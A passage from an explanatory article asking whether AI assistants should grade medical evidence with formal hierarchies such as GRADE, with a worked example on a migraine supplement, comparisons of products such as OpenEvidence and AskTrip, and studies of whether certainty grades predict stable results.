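# Should AI assistants grade evidence with formal hierarchies?

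## What are evidence hierarchies, and how could an AI assistant use one?

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of evidence by how much people should trust them, usually based on study design. Medicine has had such rankings since 1979, and companies that build AI assistants have begun to include them in their products. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether an herbal supplement prevents migraine. The assistant finds a small experiment that showed no benefit, a study of several thousand people in which those who took the supplement had far fewer attacks, an encouraging newspaper column by a neurologist, and a laboratory paper that suggests how the supplement might work. All four are relevant, but they disagree. The assistant has to decide how much each should count and what to tell the user about the disagreement.

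An AI assistant can't learn much just by counting the studies that support each answer. Consensus, an AI search engine for academic papers, shows a tally of how the papers it finds answer a yes-or-no question. Singapore Management University Libraries describes a search on whether chess training improves children's school performance: 7 studies were counted as "yes", 2 as "possibly", 4 as "mixed" and 4 as "no". Those numbers would mean little if the "yes" studies had compared chess-club members with everyone else while the "no" studies had randomly assigned children to chess lessons. An evidence hierarchy gives the assistant a reason to treat the two groups of studies differently.

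### Study designs and confounding

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance. To test the supplement, researchers might recruit 400 people with migraine, use random numbers to decide who takes the supplement and who takes an identical dummy pill, and then count attacks in both groups. A non-randomised study, often called "observational", compares groups that formed in some other way, typically because patients or their doctors chose the treatment.

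Letting people choose whether to take a treatment introduces confounding, which mixes the treatment's effect with the effects of other differences between the groups. People who buy a supplement may be richer than people who do not, or have milder migraine, or have started a prescription drug in the same month. If they then have fewer attacks, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers can adjust their statistics only for the differences they have measured. The confounding that remains is called residual confounding, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a guide to the rating system most widely used in medicine, gives it as the reason for starting observational data at a lower rating.

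When a trial assigns treatment at random, nothing that came before, such as a patient's income or the severity of their illness, can influence who gets it. The two groups therefore differ in these traits only by chance, and the differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The same is true of traits that nobody measured, which statistical adjustment can't balance. *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* (Alhazzani and Guyatt, 2018) mentions ways a randomized trial can still go wrong: staff may learn the assignments in advance and steer particular patients into one group, patients and doctors may know who got which treatment, or the trial may lose many patients before it ends.

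### The pyramid, level by level

An evidence hierarchy is commonly drawn as a pyramid. The levels below follow the usual form, as *New evidence pyramid* (Murad, Asi and colleagues, 2016) describes it, with expert opinion added at the base, as in many versions.

| Level, from the top | What it involves | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | A systematic review finds and appraises all studies on a question by a stated method; a meta-analysis pools the results of several studies statistically | Flaws in the underlying studies carry over |
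| Randomised trials | Researchers assign people to treatments by chance and compare outcomes | Small numbers, dropouts, patients unlike those who will use the treatment |
| Cohort studies | Researchers follow people with and without the treatment and see what happens to them | Confounding |
| Case–control studies | Researchers start from people who have the outcome and people who do not, and look back at who had the treatment | Confounding, and faulty memories or records |
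| Case series and case reports | Doctors describe patients, with no comparison group | No way to know how the patients would have fared otherwise |
| Laboratory and animal research, expert opinion | Scientists study mechanisms; experts draw on experience | A plausible mechanism or a confident expert may not match what happens in patients |

In the migraine example, the small experiment would outrank the much larger study of people who chose the supplement for themselves, and both would outrank the neurologist's column.

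### From a Canadian task force to GRADE

In *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Blunt (2015) credits the first true hierarchy to the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which assessed preventive care. In 1979 the task force reserved level I for evidence from at least one properly randomised trial. It put cohort and case–control studies at level II-1, comparisons between times or places at II-2, and expert opinion and clinical experience at III. The list printed with *Periodic health examination, 1999 update* (1999) instead puts controlled trials without randomisation at II-1 and moves cohort and case–control studies down to II-2.

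David Sackett, a member of the original task force, brought the ranking into clinical epidemiology, which uses studies of populations to guide the care of individual patients. Evidence-based medicine grew out of that field. Gordon Guyatt coined the name in 1991, and a working group presented the movement to the public the following year. Its early members objected to medicine's reliance on the judgement of senior doctors and held that any clinician, however eminent, should be ready to produce trial evidence for a claim. They taught with checklists at first, and Blunt dates the movement's first hierarchy to 1995. From 1998 its hierarchies also included laboratory work and opinion, at the lowest level. Blunt argues that this addition turned a guide to reading epidemiological studies into a ranking of all medical evidence.

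In *The Pyramid Schema*, Blunt traces the first known evidence pyramid to a teaching website for medical students at SUNY Downstate in Brooklyn. Martin Mellish, a course writer, drew it in the winter of 1996–97 while working with the librarian Betty Wagoner. He told Blunt that the graphic "was knocked off in 20 minutes in Paint". He made the base wide to represent a foundation, because case reports and laboratory findings raise the questions that trials later test, and the top narrow to show that trials were rare. Most later versions come with no explanation of the shape. In a systematic search completed in 2020, Blunt found 195 distinct hierarchies, so a designer who wants an assistant to follow "the" evidence hierarchy must first pick one.

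That proliferation was part of the motive for GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, it began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people who wanted to address the shortcomings of existing grading systems. They first published their approach in 2004. Its users rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty here means how confident one may be that the true effect lies in a stated range or on one side of a threshold. The rating starts from the study design, and other features of the evidence can move it up or down. By 2018, more than 100 organisations had endorsed or adopted GRADE, according to Alhazzani and Guyatt, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews. Organisations that endorse GRADE don't always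 use it, though. Blunt cites a 2014 study in which only 37% of World Health Organization guidelines used the system.

### Grading a source, a study or a body of evidence

"High-quality evidence" can mean a paper in a respectable journal, a careful study, or a body of research whose findings agree. Much of the confusion about grading comes from switching between these meanings without saying so.

A source grade rates an outlet, such as a journal or a website. Consensus, for example, marks some results "Rigorous Journal" because of the journal's rank. That label is a credential proxy, a sign of standing used in place of checking the work itself. A good journal may publish a large trial and a report on a single patient in the same issue, and its rank is the same for both. Citation counts have a similar limit. According to the University of Virginia Library's guide to Consensus, the "Highly Cited"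 tag comes with an explanation that many citations do not necessarily make a paper's results more valid.

Reviewers usually assess a single study for risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Pinotti, a librarian at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, distinguishes this assessment from evidence grading because it concerns one study at a time. A faultless trial of the supplement in 60 people might be one of ten, and a reader couldn't tell from that trial alone whether the other nine had found the opposite.

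A body of evidence is all the studies that bear on one question and one outcome. GRADE rates each body of evidence separately, so the same trials can receive different ratings for different outcomes. Ten trials might establish with high certainty that the supplement reduces attacks but leave it very uncertain whether it harms the liver, if liver damage is too rare for trials of that size to detect. According to BMJ Best Practice, a panel that wants an overall rating usually uses the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision.

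Murad and colleagues give two cases in which a study's place on the pyramid would mislead a reader about the body of evidence. The first is a meta-analysis of five randomised trials of strict blood-sugar control in hospital patients who were not critically ill. It put the relative risk of death at 0.95, a 5% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.25, so the data were compatible with anything from a 28% fall in deaths to a 25% rise. Because the estimate was so imprecise and most of the trials had not adequately concealed the assignment or blinded the participants, the evidence did not warrant a high rating, even though it came from pooled randomised trials.

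The other case is a meta-analysis of 112 surgical case series on tears of the thoracic aorta. Mortality was 9% after repair from inside the vessel, 19% after open surgery and 46% without an operation. A meta-analysis sits at the top of the pyramid, yet these patients had not been randomly assigned to treatments, and surgeons may well have declined to operate on the people least likely to survive. Murad and colleagues conclude that systematic reviews do not belong on the pyramid, and redraw them as a lens for viewing the other studies. The American Heart Association gives its top level, A, to evidence from meta-analyses, but when researchers re-rated level A evidence with GRADE, the results ranged from high to very low. An assistant that copied "level A" from a guideline and presented it as high certainty would sometimes overstate the certainty by three levels, the most that GRADE's scale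 allows.

### Filtering, weighing and labelling

An assistant can apply a ranking before it reads anything, by leaving low-ranked material out of the search. Consensus has a Medical Mode which, according to TMC Library's *AI Research is Here! Try Consensus!*, limits a search to over 1,000 top medical journals. AMBOSS, a medical reference company, narrows the search further in its AI Mode, which uses the company's own articles, its drug database and a selection of external sources. Such filters are quick and keep out a lot of poor material, but they grade by source and so have the weakness just described. They would exclude a sound migraine trial in a minor journal and keep a poor one in a famous journal, and users can't see what was left out.

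Designers can instead let the assistant read widely and give it instructions, hidden from the user, to weight some sources more heavily. Anthropic did this with the agents behind its Research feature. It reported that its early agents kept choosing content farms, pages written to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources "like academic PDFs or personal blogs". The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage in June 2025. Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' instructions helped, whereas a ranking by type of outlet would probably have put personal blogs near the bottom. Users of such a system see the answer and its citations, but they cannot tell from these how the assistant weighed the sources.

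A visible label hands part of the judgement to the user. OpenEvidence, a medical search engine for clinicians, introduced one in 2026 under the name EvidenceGrade. As described in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores each retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and finally gives the evidence behind the answer a letter:

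- **A**: the best achievable designs for the question, which may be randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted cohort studies or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- **B**: appropriate designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples.
- **C**: weaker designs, such as narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations.
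- **D**: case reports, case series, laboratory data or reasoning from mechanism.
- **U**: no grade possible.

The company adapted the scheme from GRADE, but its letter grades don't correspond to GRADE's ratings. A cohort study can earn an A, whereas GRADE starts observational evidence at low certainty. Expert opinion ranks above case series, the reverse of the usual pyramid. A strong recommendation in a guideline counts toward the top grade, although GRADE judges the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Each choice may be defensible, but with 915,000 verified US clinicians using OpenEvidence as of July 2026, many people will read the letter without knowing about these choices.

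Trip Database, another medical search company, had a different problem with labels. It planned two scores from 1 to 3 for its assistant AskTrip, one for the strength of the evidence and one for the quality of the answer. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) illustrates the difference with a question about whether 10% salicylic acid in soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The evidence scored 1 because almost none of it was direct, while the answer scored 3 because it explained the chemical difference correctly and acknowledged the lack of studies. The released version also included an overall rating in colour, and user feedback showed that people take green to mean "go". Trip Database (2026) asked its readers whether they, too, could see the green as endorsing the treatment. Within about ten days, the company had replaced the colours and the overall score with two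 neutral ratings (Trip Database, *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score*, 2026).

### The case for formal grading

Formal grading could make an assistant more consistent. Trip Database (2025) acknowledges that AI can give slightly different answers, with different references, to the same question, and a written rule about which evidence counts for more would keep at least one part of the process constant. A rule also makes ratings easier to check. If the assistant lowers a rating because the trials were small and their results conflicted, a sceptical reader can open the trials and dispute either reason, whereas calling the evidence "mixed" gives no specific reason to examine. Formal grading also leaves less room for preference. The user with migraine may badly want the supplement to work and press the assistant toward the encouraging study, while the model may be biased toward certain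 kinds of source. Alhazzani and Guyatt list among GRADE's strengths that raters must consider the entire body of relevant studies instead of a selection, which makes it harder for either the user or the assistant to pick a favourite. Evidence-based medicine had much the same appeal for junior doctors in the 1990s, who could ask a professor to name the trial. How well this works in practice depends on who applies the rule and how. BMJ Best Practice warns that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people might reasonably reach different ratings from the same evidence. With a formal scheme, they can at least find the step where they disagreed.

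## How does GRADE reach a rating?

GRADE raters frame a question, set a starting level, and then move it down or up for a fixed list of reasons. The instructions are spread across many papers published over two decades, and parts of them are out of date. The GRADE Working Group's own *GRADE Handbook* carries a notice that a newer GRADE Book is replacing it. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt and other GRADE methodologists published Core GRADE, a series of seven papers in *The BMJ* that cuts the system down to what a reviewer needs to compare one treatment with one alternative. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed the series, which departs from older guidance in a few places that can change the final rating.

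### Choosing the question and the threshold

Raters begin by writing the question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) also has them consider at this stage whether the effect might differ between groups of patients. For the migraine supplement, the question might be whether adults with frequent migraine who take it every day are less likely to need emergency care for migraine within a year than those who take no supplement. A trial that measured only a blood marker would answer a different question.

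Raters then decide what they want to be certain about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds. Raters who choose the null, meaning no difference, usually rate their certainty that the treatment has some effect. Raters who choose the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would regard as important, rate their certainty that the effect is at least that large. If the best estimate is smaller than that difference, they instead rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect, and that certainty can be high.

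The choice of threshold can change the rating even when nobody disputes the data. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The interval excludes zero, so a rater using zero as the threshold would have no reason to mark the evidence down for imprecision. A rater who considered 10 deaths per 1,000 the smallest important difference would mark it down, because the true effect might be only 6. A rater who set the smallest important difference at 5 would not. Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and Guyatt and colleagues want it to reflect the values of patients or the public. They also insist on absolute effects, because halving a risk might mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and the difference may matter a great deal to patients.

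### Starting levels

Randomised trials start at high certainty and non-randomised studies at low. Raters then subtract one level for each problem, or two if it is severe, so a body of trials that loses one level for each of two problems ends at low. The table shows what each level means according to BMJ Best Practice, and the wording that Guyatt and colleagues recommend when raters are judging whether a benefit is important.

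| Rating | How the true effect relates to the estimate | Recommended wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Raters are very confident that it is similar | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | It is probably close | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | It might be markedly different | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | It is probably markedly different | Raters are very uncertain whether there is a benefit |

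None of these levels comes with a probability, so a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 90%.

### The five reasons for rating down

To judge risk of bias, raters go through each study with a checklist, then classify the study as low or high risk. The checklist covers matters such as whether staff could foresee treatment assignments, who knew which treatment a patient was getting, and how many results are missing. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concedes that there is no definitive way to decide how many failed items should make a study high risk. One review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding classified a study as high risk if it failed a single item. A review of red and processed meat required two failed items out of seven, and a review of an antipsychotic drug and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or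 two reasonable and anything higher questionable.

To rate the body of evidence, raters consider each study's weight in the meta-analysis, which is its share of the influence on the pooled result. If high-risk studies hold most of the weight (Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 55% or 65%), raters normally rate down. If low-risk studies hold a substantial share, raters compare the two sets of results. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers relied only on the low-risk trials and deducted nothing. If the two sets had agreed, the reviewers could have kept all the trials without a deduction, because the flaws would apparently have had little effect on the results.

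Raters also consider which way a flaw would bias the result. Suppose unblinded trials find that adding a drug causes no extra side effects. Doctors who knew which patients were taking the drug would have been quick to blame it for any symptom, so the lack of blinding makes the result more believable.

Inconsistency is unexplained variation between studies' results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) has raters check how far apart the estimates lie, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the chosen threshold. A statistic called I² gives the percentage of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, but it can mislead. In 13 trials of pain-relieving injections around the knee after joint replacement, I² was about 95%, yet 12 of the trials favoured the injections. A rater asking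 only whether the injections relieve pain would therefore not rate down. If the threshold were relief of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, the rater would rate down, because five trials fell below that mark and eight were at or above it. If reviewers predicted a difference before they saw the results, such as a larger effect at higher doses, and the prediction holds up, they rate each subgroup separately.

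Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies available to answer it. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, usually see little indirectness in ordinary differences in age or health, because relative effects seldom vary much between such groups. They worry more about surrogate outcomes, such as a blood marker that stands in for something patients care about. They also discuss indirectness in the evidence on antibody treatments for covid-19. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 found that the antibodies reduced deaths. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibodies were much worse at neutralising the omicron variants, and a World Health Organization panel came to regard the same trials as very indirect evidence. The trials were as sound as before, but patients now had a different virus. Laboratory research sits near the bottom of the evidence pyramid, yet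 here it determined how much the randomised trials should count. The panel had to reason from biology, because no formula could have made that decision.

Raters judge imprecision, the uncertainty that chance leaves in an estimate, by checking whether the 95% confidence interval crosses their threshold. If it does, they rate down by at least one level. Choosing between one level and two takes judgement. A review of reduced-dose steroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because the interval included both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt and colleagues would deduct two levels. In doubtful cases, they suggest asking whether "likely" or "may" would be the better word for readers, and deducting accordingly. The wording then determines the rating, when one would expect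 the reverse, and the rater's overall impression can influence the result.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues describe an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 others, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers rarely have such a register to check. They can plot each study's result against its precision and look for a gap where small, unfavourable studies should be, though small studies may also have more favourable results because they are more biased. Statistical tests for such a gap need at least ten studies. Raters therefore record publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and Guyatt and colleagues advise suspicion when all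 the studies are small and industry paid for most of them.

### Rating up

Raters can also move non-randomised evidence up from low if they have found no reason to rate it down. Guyatt and colleagues would consider adding one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because confounding is unlikely to produce effects that large. In observational studies of sudden infant death, for example, the odds of death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back, which justifies one extra level.

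A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, can also raise the rating. Such a gradient can be misleading. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause. Older GRADE guidance also allows rating up when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is. The GRADE Working Group still lists this among the points raters must consider, but Core GRADE leaves it out.

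### Non-randomised evidence that starts high

GRADE guidance lets reviewers start evidence from non-randomised studies at high instead of low if they use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging risk of bias in such studies. Reviewers using ROBINS-I list the likely confounders, answer questions about seven kinds of bias, including confounding, and lower the rating for the bias they find. Starting at low because of confounding would therefore penalise the evidence twice for the same weakness.

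*GRADE guidance 24*, by Cuello-Garcia, Santesso and colleagues (2022), includes an example on whether vitamin D in pregnancy prevents asthma or wheezing in the child. Six non-randomised studies put the odds of asthma 24% lower with vitamin D, with a narrow interval. Using ROBINS-I, the raters deducted two levels for confounding and for how the studies selected participants, which gave a rating of low. A single randomised trial was also rated low, but because it was so small that its interval ran from half the risk to two and a half times the risk. A user who saw only "low" would not know whether to wait for a bigger study or a better-designed one.

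Organisations disagree about which studies the exception covers. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high but observational studies at low. *Technology-Enhanced Learning for Pressure Injury Prevention in Nursing*, a review of training for nurses, applied the exception to a body of evidence containing two randomised trials and one non-randomised study. It started the whole body at high, then repeated the judgement for the randomised trials alone as a check.

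In Core GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues allow reviewers to use ROBINS-I but start all non-randomised studies of treatment effects at low rather than high. They expect both starting points to lead to the same rating. The vitamin D studies fit that expectation, since two levels down from high is low. The ratings would differ if reviewers using ROBINS-I started at high, found only minor problems and deducted one level or none. Cuello-Garcia and colleagues think a finding of low risk of bias will be rare. Reviewers also have a practical reason to be cautious about ROBINS-I. Guyatt and colleagues cite research in which review teams often used its first version incorrectly and found it slow and confusing.

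Core GRADE has a narrow exception for harms that can happen only to people who receive a treatment. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found that 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone suffers this in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the study provides high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

### A worked example

Suppose a review finds five randomised trials of the migraine supplement. All are open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was taking it. Together the trials have 600 people in each arm. Over a year, 60 people without the supplement needed emergency care for migraine, compared with 36 who took it. The risks are 10% and 6%, which gives a relative risk of 0.60 and 40 fewer people per 1,000 needing emergency care.

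We can approximate the confidence interval by treating the five trials as one large trial, though a real meta-analysis would weight them separately. The standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is √(1/36 − 1/600 + 1/60 − 1/600), or about 0.20, so the 95% interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. At a baseline risk of 100 per 1,000, that is 11 to 60 fewer people per 1,000 needing emergency care.

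The raters set the smallest important difference at 10 per 1,000. The whole interval lies beyond that threshold, so they have no reason to rate down on this comparison. The margin is narrow, though, because one more emergency in the supplement group would have moved the near end of the interval to about 9 fewer per 1,000, and six more would have made the interval include no effect.

Core GRADE has a second check for when the interval clears the threshold but the effect is implausibly large, because large effects are unusual in randomised trials and early reports of them often fail to replicate. Guyatt and colleagues have raters compare the sample with the optimal information size, the number of people that a single trial would need to detect a modest effect. They apply the check "certainly" when the relative reduction exceeds 40% and "possibly" when it exceeds 30%. The supplement's reduction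 is exactly 40%, so the check is optional. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*, Guyatt tells a reviewer that a reduction above 30% can count as large, which suggests that he would run the check here.

A modest effect usually means a relative reduction of 20% or 25%. Taking 25%, the trial would have to detect a fall from 10% to 7.5%:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.075 × 0.925) ÷ (0.10 − 0.075)² ≈ 2,000

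The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The five trials have only 600 people per arm, so the raters lower the rating one level for imprecision, to moderate.

The raters next consider blinding. People who believe the supplement protects them might wait out an attack at home, while people who know they are getting nothing might go to hospital sooner. Both tendencies would exaggerate the benefit. If the raters decide that this puts an open-label trial at high risk of bias, high-risk trials hold all the weight, and the raters deduct another level. If they find no other problems, they rate the certainty of the evidence as low, meaning that the supplement *may* produce an important reduction in emergency care.

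Raters report this result on its own row of a summary-of-findings table, and liver damage would need a separate row. The table gives the relative and absolute effects, the certainty for each outcome and the reasons for any change in level, according to HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE* (2025), a summary from a global health forum. Schünemann and Higgins say the table can have up to seven outcomes in Cochrane reviews.

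The GRADE Working Group expects anyone who claims to have used GRADE to consider every reason for raising or lowering the rating and, at a minimum, to describe which evidence they assessed and how they found it. An assistant that read a few abstracts and reported "GRADE: low" without that description would not meet the requirement.

### Where careful raters could part

With the same five trials, the same threshold and no arithmetical mistakes, raters could defend different answers.

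| Judgement about the sample | Judgement about blinding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A 40% reduction is not large enough to require the sample-size check | Emergency visits are on record, so knowing the treatment matters little | High |
| The check applies and costs one level | As above | Moderate |
| The check applies and costs one level | Knowing the treatment affected who sought care | Low |
| The sample is so far short that it costs two levels | As above | Very low |

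The disagreement about blinding is probably the hardest to settle. Guyatt and colleagues see little danger in unblinded assessors when the outcome is death, which is hard to misjudge, and more danger when the outcome is subjective. An emergency visit has features of both, because the hospital records it reliably but the patient decides whether to go. Even when the outcome is death, raters would have to consider whether doctors who knew which group each patient was in gave one group more of some other effective treatment. Guyatt and colleagues would worry about this in a trial for heart failure, which has many potent treatments, but much less in one for multiple sclerosis, where no additional treatment has been shown to affect mortality.

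Raters could also disagree about how much to deduct for imprecision. Under the flow chart in *Core GRADE 2*, raters consider deducting two levels for a relative risk when the upper end of its interval is at least three times the lower end. Here the ratio is 0.89 to 0.40, or about 2.2, which points to one level. But in the Clarity Research answers, Guyatt says that raters can deduct two levels if the sample is far below the optimal information size, and that they may use the more conservative 20% reduction to calculate that size. For the supplement, that would mean about 3,200 people per arm, more than five times the number in the trials, so a rater who followed his answer could reasonably deduct two levels.

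The other thresholds matter less in this case than one might expect, because raters who set them differently can still reach the same rating as someone who used the sample-size check. A rater who set the smallest important difference at 15 per 1,000 would find that the interval crossed it and would deduct a level without calculating a sample size. A rater who kept the threshold at 10 but assumed a baseline risk of 8% would also deduct a level, since the interval would then run from about 9 to 48 fewer per 1,000. Funding could matter more. If the supplement's manufacturer had paid for all five trials, a rater could suspect publication bias and deduct another level, and five trials are too few for a statistical test to allay that suspicion.

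Guyatt advises raters to look at the whole picture before settling on a rating. A reviewer asked him about two large trials with a relative risk of death of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. He was inclined to deduct two levels for imprecision, but said that if the evidence had already lost a level for another reason, a rater might deduct only one to avoid a rating of very low. The deductions are therefore not independent, and adding them up mechanically can give a different rating from the one an experienced rater would choose.

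Another reviewer had a single small trial with only one event in the treatment group and felt that GRADE made the evidence look too certain. Guyatt replied that the reviewer must have misapplied GRADE, because ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", or informed overall impressions. He suggested that even deducting three levels for imprecision might be right, an option that Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues (2022) also allow. Letting the rater's impression overrule the count keeps the rules from producing absurd results, but it weakens one of the arguments for formal grading, that a written rule leaves less room for preference. A biased rater can adjust the deductions until the rating matches the bias.

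### Certainty and strength of recommendation

A certainty rating describes the evidence, while a recommendation is advice about what to do. The GRADE Working Group classes recommendations as strong or conditional (also called "weak"). According to BMJ Best Practice, a strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, and a weak one means that their choices would probably vary. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) bases the strength mainly on the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, and the balance of benefits, harms and burdens. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter more when the decision is for a whole population.

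The strength of a recommendation depends only partly on the certainty of the evidence. Guideline panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, so the low rating for the supplement would normally lead to a conditional one. Better trials might not change that. Suppose they showed with high certainty that the supplement spares 40 people per 1,000 an emergency visit but makes a third of users nauseous every day. Some people would accept the nausea and others would not, so the recommendation would stay conditional. In special circumstances, a panel can also make a strong recommendation from weak evidence, as the World Health Organization panel did when it advised against the covid-19 antibodies after omicron appeared.

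An assistant could rate the evidence on the supplement without knowing anything about the person asking, but to recommend it, the assistant would have to know how much that person minds nausea and wants to avoid another night in an emergency department.

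## Do higher grades predict more reliable results?

If GRADE works, results rated high certainty should be right more often than results rated low. A direct test would require the true effects of many treatments, which nobody knows. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) used stability as a substitute, on the reasoning that estimates close to the truth should change less as new studies arrive than estimates far from it.

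### What stability can miss

A stable result can still be wrong if all the studies share a flaw. If the lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit in the five trials of the migraine supplement, five more open-label trials would probably exaggerate it too, and the pooled estimate would hardly move. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, recall that many observational studies suggested hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40–50%. Doctors advised millions of women to take it for that reason, until a randomised trial found the opposite. The original estimate might have scored well on a stability test that used only further observational studies.

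Stability tests are also lenient because an updated meta-analysis still includes the old studies. Suppose the first five trials of the supplement found a relative risk of 0.60, and new trials with the same total statistical weight found 0.90. The pooled relative risk would be √(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.73. The test would measure a change from 0.60 to 0.73, although the new trials found only a quarter of the original risk reduction.

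A stability test can also fail an unbiased estimate, because results from small trials vary a lot by chance and the estimate can drift or lose its statistical significance. Stability tests are therefore better at exposing chance errors than bias. They also don't quite match what raters judge under Core GRADE. A rater who was confident that the supplement spares at least 10 people per 1,000 an emergency visit would still be right if the estimate fell from 40 to 20, but a stability test could count that drop as a failure.

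### Rewinding strong evidence

Gartlehner and colleagues began with 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reports. Each contained more than eight randomised trials, and the Cochrane reviewers had rated each one high. An investigator then recreated earlier stages of the research, for example by pooling only the first four or six trials, and wrote up each stage with the information a rater would need, producing 160 documents. Thirteen professional reviewers rated the documents, two to each, without seeing the final Cochrane results. They used a version of GRADE adapted for research centres funded by the US government, which calls the lowest level "insufficient". The team counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size, and tried three definitions of "similar".

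In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of systematic reviews estimated how often results at each grade of evidence would remain stable. They expected at least 86% of high-grade results to remain stable, but Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. For insufficient evidence, respondents expected no more than 33%, but 54% of those estimates were stable even under the strictest definition. Only moderate-grade results were about as stable as respondents expected.

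The team also calculated a concordance index, which measures how well the grades separate stable from unstable estimates. It is the probability that, in a random pair of one stable and one unstable estimate, the stable one has the higher grade, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect grades would score 1. GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58, and even the highest confidence limit was only 0.67.

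That is a poor result, but the team's choice of documents may have made GRADE look worse than it is. Every document came from a topic on which the evidence eventually became strong. Topics where later trials contradicted promising early ones might never have earned a high rating, which would have kept them out of the sample. Their absence probably made the low ratings look too pessimistic. Ties also pulled the index toward 0.5, because the scale is coarse and 68 of the 160 documents were rated moderate. Only 17 documents were rated high, and 12 of them (71%) were stable, when 15 would have met expectations.

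The survey may have set the wrong expectations for GRADE. After seeing the results, the team repeated the test using the values within the expected ranges that were closest to the observed ones, and the fit became satisfactory under two of the three definitions. Choosing targets this way favors GRADE, and it can't improve the concordance index, which depends only on the order of the grades. *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, a conference summary of the study by Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, concluded that the grades seemed too low in general but that GRADE was still a suitable way for reviewers to convey uncertainty. Both can be true, because raters can report their doubts faithfully even when those doubts poorly predict which results will change.

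Some of the final Cochrane ratings may also have been too high. In *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues checked whether outcomes rated high certainty in 100 Cochrane reviews had enough data to rule out chance errors by conventional standards. 38% did not. When the team rated those outcomes again, they judged that 74% of them, or about 28 of the original 100, should not have been rated high under existing guidance. The problem was much more common for harms (47%) than for benefits (12%). An assistant that repeats a published "high certainty" rating therefore has weaker support for telling a user that a drug is safe than for saying that it works.

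### Following reviews through their updates

Djulbegovic and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, used ratings that Cochrane reviewers had already published. They found 150 reviews of randomised trials updated with new data between 2016 and 2021, and compared the main result in the original version with that in the latest. The table shows how often the direction of the effect and its statistical significance both stayed the same. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of reviews at each level.

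| Original rating | Reviews | Direction and significance unchanged | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% | 78–98% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% | 61–86% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% | 50–77% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% | 57–87% |

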